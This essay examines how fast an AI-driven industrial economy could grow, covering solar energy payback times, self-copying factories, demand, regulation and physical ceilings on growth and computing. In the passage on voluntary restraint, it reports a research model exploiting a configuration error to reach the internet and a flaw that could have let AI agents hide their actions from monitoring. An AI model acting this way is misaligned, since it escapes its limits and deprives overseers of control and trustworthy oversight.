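The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to produce the energy used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. Ten panels produce enough energy each day to make one more, so the stock of panels cannot grow faster than 10% a day, even if nothing else limits growth. In general, the growth rate cannot exceed 1/*T*, where *T* is the payback time, so the doubling time is at least 0.693*T*, or about seven days for these panels. The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because new panels help to make more panels.

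The same limit applies to any economy that runs on these panels, unless it keeps getting more output from each unit of energy. Today's large silicon solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them.

### How little energy a material can take

Engineers could shorten the payback time by using less energy per kilogram of material or fewer kilograms per watt. Thermodynamics limits how far they can reduce the energy per kilogram. For example, turning iron ore into iron means separating iron atoms from oxygen atoms, which takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the process. Chemists calculate this minimum from the Gibbs free energy. For most materials, it is between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram.

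Industry is fairly close to the minimum energy needed to produce the most important metals. Binder allows 13 megajoules per kilogram of steel, where the minimum is 6.6, and 76 per kilogram of aluminium, where the minimum is 29. The best plants for both metals use only about twice the minimum, and this ratio has barely changed in decades. Getting closer usually requires extra equipment, such as waste heat recovery systems, which also takes energy to build.

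Some processes use far more energy than the theoretical minimum but are still hard to improve. The minimum for copper is below zero, because the sulphur in its ore releases energy as it burns off. Producing a kilogram still takes about 37 megajoules, partly because miners have to crush some 200 tonnes of rock for every tonne of metal. Titanium makers also use far more energy than the minimum, and every attempt to replace their process has failed.

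Using less material offers much larger savings.

### A solar farm that lasts one year

Binder designs every part of his solar power system to last one year instead of the usual 25, because durability is worth little in an economy that doubles every few weeks.

The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Robots would unroll it over the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, and each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer captures visible light, and the lower one captures the near-infrared light that passes through the upper. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, staples included, and takes 4.1 megajoules to make, nearly half of it for the plastic. At a sunny site it would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it would take 1.2 days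 to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which raises the voltage for transmission. Together, the cables and converter take about half as much energy to make as the film. Binder uses silicon switches in the converter because crystals of silicon carbide, the better material, grow too slowly for an economy that doubles this fast. Using silicon makes the converter's iron core 2.7 times as heavy.

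Bare aluminium wires on steel towers then carry the power at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential. Doubling the voltage would cut the metal in the wires to a quarter, but the wires would have to hang higher, on heavier towers. A 1,000-kilometre line takes more energy to build than the film and the batteries combined.

Binder chooses iron-air batteries to supply power at night. Charging one turns iron ore into metallic iron, which releases energy when it reacts with air. These batteries return only about 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material per unit of energy stored. His figures imply about 12 hours of storage, three times as much as in his earlier all-solar economy. The batteries also reduce the aluminium needed, because without them the line would have to carry the midday peak,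 which takes about 2.5 times as much conductor for the same average power.

For a farm with storage and a 1,000-kilometre line, the energy needed for each watt of average output breaks down as follows.

| Part | Energy to build (megajoules per watt) | Contribution to payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Solar film | 0.15 | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 days |
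| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 days |

If industry could make every material using the thermodynamic minimum energy, the energy payback time would fall to 3.4 days. With present processes, a farm with no storage or transmission line would generate the energy used to build it in 1.7 days.

### From ten days to sixteen

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double every seven days if it involved no waiting and factories were free.

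The waiting is short in Binder's design because he assumes plenty of robots and factories close together. On average, the system spends energy 2.4 days before it gets any back. Copper and nickel each take about a week to refine, but they account for only about 4% of the energy. A solar farm that robots finish at sunset also produces no power until morning.

Factories matter more. Binder's aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and produces metal that embodies 62 terajoules a year. After about 16 days, as much energy has gone into the metal as into the cell. A cell that ran for decades would add almost nothing to the energy cost of each kilogram, but in a fast-growing economy most cells are new and have not yet produced much. The average age of equipment is 1/*g*, so faster growth makes each panel more expensive in energy. Binder's limit therefore satisfies

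g(T + Kg) = 1

Here *T*, the payback time with free factories, is 10.4 days. To get *K*, he multiplies each production step's share of *T* by the time its plant takes to break even, and adds up the results. For this system *K* is 154 days², which gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Construction time and other delays lengthen the doubling time to 16 days.

| What the calculation includes | Maximum growth rate per year | Minimum doubling time |
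|---|---|---|
| Energy to build the solar system | 35 | 7 days |
| The same, with supply delays | 29 | 9 days |
| Solar system and factories, without delays | 20 | 13 days |
| Solar system and factories, with delays | 16 | 16 days |

The construction times are very optimistic. Binder assumes that robots would build most plants in two to three weeks and the hottest ones, such as the aluminium smelter, in up to five. If every plant took 168 days, as Tesla's Shanghai factory did, the same equations would give a doubling time of about 32 days. Binder also tried factories that need as much equipment as today's, and found that the minimum doubling time without delays rose from 13 days to 32. Both changes together would give a doubling time of roughly two months, still far shorter than the 17 months or more that he found for an all-electric economy with present methods.

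Several parts of the design are unproven. Laboratories have made small perovskite cells of this type with an efficiency of 28%, but nobody produces them at scale, and Binder assumes that large sheets would reach about 25% and survive a year outdoors. A catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and a simpler one would lower the batteries' efficiency to about 50%. The language model Claude helped to design the components, sized the factories and estimated how long they would take to build. Binder compared the ten most important processes with their nearest equivalents in today's economy, and most of his plants weighed between a sixth as much and the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but a comparison with whole industries cannot show that a particular lightweight factory would work. Binder advises against taking the precise numbers too seriously.

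### What would hold back everything else

Fast energy production would not by itself make the whole economy grow fast. In Binder's model of the present economy without offices and other facilities for people, making energy free raised the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. The doubling time fell from seven months to between five and six, and industries such as steel and machine tools became the main limit.

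Those industries could improve too. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but vehicles, robots and chips might, because they need long supply chains and advanced manufacturing. He has no comparable design for them because it is much harder to work out from physics how quickly a chip plant could copy itself than how much aluminium a power line needs.

An advanced chip wafer now takes 90 days to process, and an economy that doubles every 16 days grows about 50-fold in that time. The resources that go into a wafer at the start could therefore have grown 50-fold by the time the chips were ready if invested elsewhere. Chips that are a negligible expense when the economy doubles yearly could become a very large one, unless engineers shortened the process or used simpler chips.

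### Proposals for self-copying industry

The idea of a solar-powered industry that copies itself is much older than Binder's design. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a 1995 proposal by Lackner and Wendt for a colony of specialised machines, called auxons, that would use sunlight, air and ordinary dirt to build more machines and enlarge its field of solar cells. According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, the two men wanted to take carbon dioxide out of the air and turn it into rock. They concluded that buying enough machinery to do this would bankrupt anyone, so the machines would have to build one another.

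They considered a system covering a million square kilometres, about 4% of North America. At 40 watts per square metre, Binder's film would produce 40 terawatts from that area, about twice humanity's present energy use, before storage and transmission losses.

An auxon would have a mass of about 20 kilograms and copy itself in about 140 days. A 100-ton lunar factory that NASA proposed in the early 1980s would take one year, and a 443-ton space probe designed by Freitas would take almost 54 years. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* places all three close to a trend in which replication time rises with the fourth root of mass, so that a machine 16 times as heavy takes twice as long. The fit is loose, because the probe is about four times as heavy as the lunar factory and should take about 1.5 times as long on this trend, but its designer expected it to take more than 50 times as long. All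 three times are for designs that exist only on paper.

### What living things prove

Organisms already copy themselves, and the fastest microalgae double every couple of hours in good conditions. *The Industrial Explosion* also considers animals, because bacteria and algae may be too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies take a week to grow from egg to adult, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become about 200 in eight days, a doubling time of a little over a day. Rats, which are stronger and much more intelligent, can double in about six weeks.

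These examples show that no law of nature prevents a complicated object with a brain from copying itself in days. They are weaker evidence about an industrial economy, because flies and rats eat food that plants have already made, and their doubling times leave out the time it takes to grow it. This is like counting a factory that assembles robots but not the steelworks and power stations that supply it. Algae make their own food from sunlight, but as Binder points out, they cannot generate electricity, hold a large rigid shape or send energy over long distances.

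Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots could double, based on a comparison with organisms. One reader objected that the comparison should instead give a lower limit on the achievable speed, since evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, just as machines can move faster than a cheetah. The objection is right about self-copying in general, because an organism that doubles in a day shows that at least this speed is possible. But an industrial system has to do things that no organism does, such as smelt metal and make chips, and these might make it slower than any organism. Biology therefore sets no firm limit in either direction on how fast machines that can rebuild an economy could double.

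Another reader argued that Davidson and Hadshar were too optimistic, because today's solar panels take so long to generate the energy used to make them. Someone replied that no physical law requires this to take a year, and gave the example of duckweed, a small floating plant that runs on sunlight and multiplies far faster. Binder's design supports this reply, provided the film works outdoors.

Another suggestion was to breed huge numbers of small, fast-growing creatures and reassemble their tissue into large working animals, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. These animals would then build ordinary mines and factories. Nobody knows how to do this, but it would not depend on worldwide supply chains.

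### What nanotechnology could and could not escape

Nanotechnology is the usual candidate for growth much faster than Binder's. Small machines have more surface area relative to their mass, so they can take in material faster for their size. Davidson and Hadshar point out that small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones.

However, molecular precision would not change the strength of chemical bonds, which limits how much energy a kilogram of matter can store before it breaks apart. Making strong bonds also takes energy, so a battery usually needs several times as much energy to build as it can hold. Binder's iron-air battery needs 3.8 times as much, even though its main ingredient is almost free. Nanotechnology would not make metals conduct much better either. Binder concludes that a nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a continent would still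 need weeks to double.

A factory could avoid storing and transmitting energy by working only in daylight and using energy where it collects it. The thickness of the solar film would then be the main limit. Binder says he cannot rule out energy production doubling in several days under those conditions. A factory that never moved anything far would have to find all its materials nearby, which might be harder than collecting the energy.

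### How soon the Earth fills up

Growth at any of these speeds would soon run out of room on Earth. Binder calculates that covering all land with his film would yield about 6,000 terawatts. Energy use is 18 terawatts today, so it could double only about 8.4 times before the film covered all the land. That would take a little over eight years at one doubling a year, or four and a half months at one doubling every 16 days.

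The 6-petawatt estimate seems to be based on all land being as sunny as a good solar site, and to exclude losses from storage and long-distance transmission. Including those losses would reduce the total to about 4 petawatts, only about half a doubling less. Further growth would then have to come from the oceans, other power sources or space. Waste heat could also restrict energy use.

Some elements would run short earlier. The table compares the amounts Binder's system needs with reserves, the deposits that miners could work profitably today.

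| Element | Energy system that would use up reserves | Doublings from 18 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | about 60 terawatts | 1.8 |
| Iodine | about 70 terawatts | 1.9 |
| Tin | about 480 terawatts | 4.7 |
| Nickel | about 540 terawatts | 4.9 |
| Copper | about 1,100 terawatts | 5.9 |

Running out of reserves need not stop growth. Industry could extract iodine from seawater at a higher price, and engineers could probably find a perovskite that contains no caesium. Copper looks like a tighter limit than Binder suggests. He writes that it would limit growth only once panels covered most of the land, but by his own figures known copper resources would run out at 1,700 terawatts, with less than a third of the land covered, even on the wider estimate of 1.5 billion tonnes. Replacing copper with aluminium would postpone the shortage.

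Short-lived panels would also need recycling. While the economy doubles every few weeks, worn-out panels are a tiny part of the total. Once growth stops, the economy has to replace the whole system every year. That would take only about 3% of the energy the system produces, but mines would have to replace every tonne of tin or nickel lost in the process.

### Could growth speed up before then?

Better technology would arrive gradually, so growth might start at one doubling a year and accelerate. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same number of robots can make copies twice as fast. *The Industrial Explosion* uses experience curves to estimate how soon this would happen. In the industries Davidson and Hadshar looked at, production usually had to double between one and ten times to halve the cost. The figure was three doublings for the economy as a whole and only 0.2 for computer chips.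 They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

The next table applies this range to the eight doublings that the Earth's land has room for, starting from a doubling time of one year and assuming smooth improvement.

| Doublings of robots needed to double the growth rate | Time for eight doublings | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|
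| 1 | 2 years | about 1.4 days |
| 3 | 4.1 years | about 8 weeks |
| 5 | 5.2 years | about 4 months |

Davidson and Hadshar expect much more acceleration. They assume that the Earth could support 100 trillion humanoid robots, each using 100 watts. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 so far, so robot production could double about 30 times. Their middle estimate is that the doubling time would fall to a few hours, and their most aggressive estimate is less than a second. In a second, a square metre of Binder's film delivers about a hundred-thousandth of the energy needed to make it, so the doubling time would have to level off long before it became that short.

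The 30 doublings are also misleading, because they start from an industry that barely exists. Robots need mines, power stations and factories, which are already large and have far fewer doublings left. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other equipment with a slower experience curve could hold back growth. (They present the whole estimate as a rough research note.)

Shortening solar power's payback time from about a year to ten days would mean halving it about five times. If each halving takes three doublings of production, this would take about 15 doublings. Solar farms now generate an average of roughly 0.3 terawatts, so their output could double only about 14 times before they covered all the land. If the improvement came only from making more panels, the land would therefore be full by the time the ten-day design was ready. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* expected superintelligent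 AI to need fewer doublings than people have needed for the same improvement. For Binder's 16-day system to matter on Earth, AI researchers would probably have to develop most of it before factories had made many panels.

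## Whether demand, regulation or choice sets the pace

Even if self-copying factories could double in number every year or every few weeks, the economy might grow much more slowly, because people decide how much to build. Someone has to want the output, governments have to allow the construction, and the machines' owners have to prefer more machines to other uses of the same steel and power. On this view, households, firms and governments set the pace of growth in practice, rather than intelligence or physics.

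### Who would buy the output?

Most production today eventually supplies something people want. If output doubled every year and its mix stayed the same, someone who now buys a car every ten years would have to buy one every other day after eleven years. Nobody wants that many cars, so sceptics expect people's wants to limit growth.

Demand would hardly limit growth at first. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three doublings, not counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

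But people would need incomes to buy these things, and automation could take away their wages. Total income would still match total output, but most of it would go to the owners of the machines, who would have little commercial reason to build houses for people who could not pay. Binder also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

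A common reply is that growth does not need consumers. Automated factories on an empty planet could keep doubling as long as whoever controlled them wanted more factories. On Earth, rival governments could put unlimited resources into an arms race, or a movement could try to remake the world to fit its religion or ideology. Sceptics answer that these are particular scenarios, and that people who forecast very fast growth usually present it as a continuation of the ordinary economy.

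The sceptics are right that private firms build factories because they expect to sell something, so a boom in which factories mainly supply other factories lasts only while investors expect a final buyer. A government that wants military power doesn't need such a buyer. If growth continued long after households had what they wanted, governments and a few very rich owners would probably be driving it.

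Competition could also weaken the incentive to invent. A conversation with the economist Phil Trammell, published by Epoch AI, raises the possibility that innovators need a temporary monopoly to recover their costs, which would end too soon if new products replaced one another quickly. Suppose an AI model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $500 million a year until a rival releases a better one. If that happens after six months, the developer recovers only a quarter of the cost. But if AI made development ten times cheaper, the model would pay for itself in less than three months. The argument also applies only to new designs, so firms could still build more factories of a kind they already understood.

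### How consumption slows growth

Consumption slows growth even if people never run out of wants, because an economy cannot reinvest what it consumes. Binder estimates the effect with a standard model of saving, in which a planner weighs consumption now against greater consumption later. The best growth rate is then

g = (G − ρ)/η

Here *G* is the maximum growth rate, reached when everything is reinvested. The discount rate ρ (rho) measures how much less the planner values the future than the present, partly because a catastrophe might prevent anyone from enjoying it. The exponent η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling people's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them, and if η is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. Most estimates lie between 1 and 2.

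Binder's maximum for *G*, after he allows for poorer ores and construction delays, is 0.59 a year. If η is 1.5 and ρ is 0.1, growth falls to about 0.33 a year, close to the 0.32 in Binder's illustration. The economy then doubles in a little over two years instead of 14 months.

The table shows the effect of other choices, assuming that growth is proportional to the share of output reinvested after replacing worn-out equipment.

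| Share reinvested | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 55% | 0.32 | 2.1 years |
| 20% | 0.12 | 6 years |
| 5% | 0.03 | 23 years |

(Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That implies a maximum rate of about 0.83 a year, and with a maximum of 0.59 it would take 28 months.)

If an automated economy added as small a share of its output to its stock of equipment as the American economy does now, it would take more than a decade to double. Fast growth therefore requires people to save far more than they do today. They would have a strong reason to, since a dollar of capital would grow to about $1.80 within a year if its owner reinvested all the earnings. The few people who owned most of the machines could also save most of their income without hardship.

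### Permission to build

Governments can also stop projects that investors want to fund. In 2026 Texas tried to stop the construction of data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, cites a CNN figure that a quarter of America's planned AI construction is in the state.

On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres that wanted to connect to the grid, and paused further approvals in the meantime. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), companies had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts of new demand, more than five times the state's record peak. On 20 August regulators allowed the grid operator, ERCOT, to go on processing projects and classify them conditionally while it checked them, but final approval still depended on the audit.

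On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres as well. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners found the agency was still clearing some construction permits, and that it then suspended them and shut down its automated filing system. On 3 November Abbott lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws.

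The agency returned to normal reviews on 16 November, eight weeks after Abbott's letter. The first permit after the pause appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026). ERCOT was still working on the grid audit on 3 December and planned to finish by 10 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and has promised an immediate moratorium. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* reports that developers are hurrying to get approvals before then.

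It is hard to tell how much construction the pauses prevented. The chairman of the state's utility commission expected that much of the 474 gigawatts would never arrive, and Kern finds that the projects being built tend to have a customer and their own power supply. The episode still shows that public opposition can interrupt a boom even in a state that had welcomed the industry.

The long-run effect of regulation depends on the form it takes. Suppose an industry with 100 plants could double every year. A single six-month pause would delay all its later growth by six months. A predictable one-year wait for permits might matter less, because companies could apply a year early for the plants they expected to need. But if regulators could approve only 100 new plants a year, the industry would have 600 plants after five years instead of 3,200, and its growth rate would keep falling.

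Binder argues that a few years' delay in putting AI to use would hardly matter, because nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This argument works for pauses and slow paperwork, but not for a fixed limit on the rate of approvals, which would make growth linear instead of exponential for as long as the limit lasted.

Moorhouse's summary of his interview with Binder describes roughly annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. Binder's data reflect the cost of complying with American rules in 2017. But officials then did not have to approve a doubling of the country's power stations and mines every year, so the data cannot show whether they would.

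### Would restraint last?

Binder accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another state, which would collect the profits. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots.

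Small differences in policy would quickly lead to large differences in power. Binder considers two countries that start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces more than twice as much as the second after two years. A country that cared only about its own comfort might still invest heavily to avoid falling behind.

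Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, published by Forethought, discusses why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether they could lose the race to human-level AI but still achieve industrial dominance.

Differences in saving are one way this could happen. A democracy might automate its economy two years before an authoritarian rival of the same size, but grow at 0.32 a year because its citizens consume much of the output. If the rival then reinvested everything and grew at 0.59 a year, it would catch up in less than two and a half years. The rival could also overrule people who objected to a new mine or power line. However, this assumes that the regime builds useful things, and a government that ignores prices and complaints may be slow to notice when it doesn't.

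There is little evidence yet on how long voluntary restraint can last. In September 2026 OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, after tightening its security and repairing flaws its own AI agents had found in tests.

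On 22 October the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

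OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company will stop valuable work when it loses confidence in its safeguards. The pause is a weak test of Binder's argument, because the company stopped to make repairs and gave its rivals only 11 days to gain on it. If AI research effort doubled every 2.6 months, as MacAskill and Moorhouse project, 11 days would be about a seventh of the doubling time.

Binder also claims that the temptation to allow the machines would never fade, but opposition to them may also persist. After Texas resumed issuing air permits for data centers, analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expected the decision to strengthen demands for Hinojosa to take a firm stand, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*.

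Voters may have less power to stop construction later, though. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep rulers accountable. A government with automated factories and weapons could more easily ignore people who objected to a nearby power station. A public that wanted lasting limits might have to secure them before full automation.

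### From possible to likely

These uncertainties support the comment on Moorhouse's interview that Binder's calculations give very little evidence about how likely an industrial explosion is. The calculations remove one reason for doubt by showing that known production methods would allow very fast growth. They also show how much a country or company could gain by pursuing such growth, which makes an attempt more likely. They cannot show that AI will be able to do all the necessary work, or that people will choose to invest.

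Binder thinks that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. But growth could also be slow if people automated everything and then consumed nearly all the output or restricted construction. Consumption alone is unlikely to slow growth that much, since holding it to 3% a year would mean reinvesting only 5% of output despite enormous returns. A legal limit on construction could slow growth more easily.

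One participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* gives a reason for caution: American growth stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity, modern chemicals and computers. The other, Tamay Besiroglu, replies that growth models predict something different if AI can substitute for human workers. None of the earlier technologies could do that across the whole economy.

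An industrial explosion is also more likely when more countries could start one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that full automation works and, if it does, any one country has a 70% chance of saving enough, a 70% chance of permitting the construction, and a 70% chance of not holding back for other reasons. The chance of an industrial explosion in that country is 24%. But if ten countries make their choices independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 69%, almost as high as the 70% chance that automation works.

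These probabilities are invented, but they show why Binder can expect fast growth somewhere even if most countries refuse it. His conclusion depends on the choices being independent. An enforceable treaty, or control over the supply of advanced chips, might stop all ten at once.

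## Physical ceilings on energy, computation and growth

Physics would eventually slow growth even if nobody chose to limit it. Growth at a steady percentage rate, if it continues long enough, requires more matter or energy than a civilisation could ever reach. Several calculations estimate when this would happen. At the present pace, most of the dates are centuries or millennia away, but they are much closer if growth speeds up.

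### Counting atoms

Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, considered what would happen if the world economy kept doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years. It would double about 670 times, growing by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support, on average, an economy as large as that of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

Growth would run into physical limits much sooner than that. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), after 3,000 years at Hanson's rate, every atom in the galaxy would have to support one person's share of today's economy. If the economy doubled every 20 years, which is closer to the record of the past 75 years, this would take 4,000 years.

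The exact number of atoms hardly affects these dates. Unenumerated's *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009) suggests there may be more "room at the bottom" than Hanson's count allows. But even if each atom could do the work of a million atoms, the economy would gain only 20 more doublings, or 300 years of growth.

The step from atoms to value is easier to dispute, because no law of physics fixes how much an arrangement of atoms can be worth to someone. In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan imagines a universe with one inhabitant and a virtual reality machine that grants his every wish. Caplan asks why we shouldn't call that person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson replied that virtual experiences, however enjoyable, are unlikely to be worth that much. (He also thinks that innovation itself must end, which is a separate claim.)

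Holden Karnofsky makes a similar argument about 2% growth on his blog, Cold Takes, and grants that it is not a mathematical proof. He thinks a civilisation that had learned how best to arrange matter would probably approach the limits quickly rather than grow at 2% a year for thousands of years. This seems a fair reading of Hanson's calculation, which is strong evidence against many millennia of steady growth but gives no reason to expect slow growth first.

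### The speed of light

Hanson's ceiling is too generous in one respect. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so nobody could reach all of it within 10,000 years. A civilisation that spreads in every direction at speed *v* has, after *t* years, reached a sphere with a volume of

V = (4/3)π(vt)³

The growth rate of this volume is (d*V*/d*t*)/*V* = 3/*t*. If resources are evenly spread and the civilisation already uses everything it has reached, its resources can grow by at most 3% a year after a century of expansion, 0.3% a year after 1,000 years and 0.03% a year after 10,000.

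The speed *v* cancels out of the growth rate. Craft that travel at a tenth of the speed of light reach only a thousandth of the volume they could reach at light speed, but both volumes grow at the same percentage rate. The speed of light matters because it prevents a civilisation from escaping the limit by travelling ever faster.

In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, von Hoerner (1975) concluded that settling other stars could not solve a crisis of population growth, even with perfect technology. Freitas similarly argues in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that self-replicating probes cannot spread faster than their medium permits, no matter how fast they build copies.

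The formula limits resources rather than output, so the economy could grow faster than its resources while people learned to get more from each kilogram or watt. The limit does not yet restrict humanity, whose energy use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output. Over billions of years, the expansion of the universe would make the limit stricter by carrying most galaxies out of reach.

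Matter is also unevenly spread, so the resources within reach would grow in spurts, as ivy0 notes in *Can Exponential Economic Growth Continue Forever?* Light-speed craft leaving the Sun would find almost nothing for four years, then reach the three stars of Alpha Centauri within a few months and triple the starlight available. Beyond a thousand light-years or so, they would start to run out of stars above and below the galaxy's thin disc, and the growth rate would fall towards 2/*t*. After crossing the galaxy, they would find little until they reached the next one. The 3/*t* rule is therefore a rough average, which a civilisation could exceed for a while whenever it reached a rich region.

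In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy calculates that energy use growing 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, would take just over 400 years to exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth and about 2,400 years to exceed the combined output of every star in the galaxy. Energy use could not reach the galaxy's output that soon, because light takes far longer to cross the galaxy.

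A rough calculation shows when growth would outrun light. There are about 15,000 stars within 100 light-years, according to Singularity Weblog's *Limiting Factors*. Suppose that light-speed craft left today, that the stars were evenly spread and on average as bright as the Sun, and that collectors captured all their light as soon as the craft arrived. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would then overtake the supply in about 2,200 years. Slower craft or delays in building the collectors would bring the date forward, but not to before the civilisation had used up the Sun's own output. (*Limiting Factors* puts the clash only 300 years away at 3% growth, but it seems to assume that the economy needs a new planet each time it adds its present size.)

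### How far computers could improve

Physics also limits computers, though some of the limits are so high that no machine is likely to come near them. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if it turned all its mass into energy for computing. A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

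A laptop performed about 10¹⁰ operations a second when Lloyd wrote. If computers kept doubling in power every two years, they would reach his limit in about 250 years, though he thought the trend was highly unlikely to last that long.

Seth Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, with its memory at about a billion degrees. It would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, it would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun produces.

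Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would give off at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, nearly 200 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Computers can in principle avoid this heat by using reversible operations, which erase nothing, but they still need some energy to correct errors.

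Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, looked for a limit on the total computing any civilisation could ever do. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, matter beyond a certain distance can never be reached. They imagined sending out a shell of self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. The machines could send energy back from only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon, and the stretching of space would reduce the energy of that radiation by another factor of eight on average. That leaves about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

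They then divided this energy by the least energy needed to process one bit at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, the lowest temperature an accelerating universe allows without constant refrigeration. This gave 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. They concluded that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation, which is enough time for about 400 doublings, one every 18 months, starting from a single bit. Krauss later gave a figure of less than 400 years for our own civilisation, partly because computing power had already been growing for a century.

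Krauss and Starkman's calculation shows that endless exponential growth in computing is impossible, but it is a poor guide to when growth would stop. Moore's law would have to end well before their 600-year limit, because machines could travel no more than 600 light-years in that time and would need billions of years to collect the energy the calculation assumes.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much further "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in software) can grow. Its estimate is closer to what engineers might attain.

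| Source of improvement | Room left |
|---|---|
| Software | about 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | about 10⁶-fold |
| More chips, powered by sunlight on Earth | about 10⁵-fold |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | a further 10⁹-fold |

Together these come to about 10²³-fold on Earth and 10³²-fold with all the Sun's energy. Forethought presents the estimate as a rough research note.

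The software figure comes from a comparison with the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. Before OpenAI released GPT-6, Forethought assumed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations. If each operation were equally useful, software would be at least 100,000 times less efficient than a brain. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might improve efficiency by a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. No law of physics supports this range, so it is the least secure part of the estimate.

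The chip figure has a firmer basis, because Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, and the limit would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹. But chips of the present kind could improve only about 200-fold, and the rest of the millionfold gain depends on a kind of chip that nobody has yet made. Reversible computing could in principle be even more efficient.

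The estimate for chips on Earth is high because it assumes that solar power could increase the economy's energy capture 3,000-fold, to about 54,000 terawatts. That is nine times what Binder's film would collect from all the land on Earth, so industry would have to use much of the ocean too. With land alone, the estimate would be about a tenth as large.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. A planet can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming with a simple model. With their values for the Earth, it becomes

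ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here Δ*T* is the warming in degrees Celsius, and *Q* is the added heat in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins, and the 238 is the sunlight it absorbs, also in watts per square metre.

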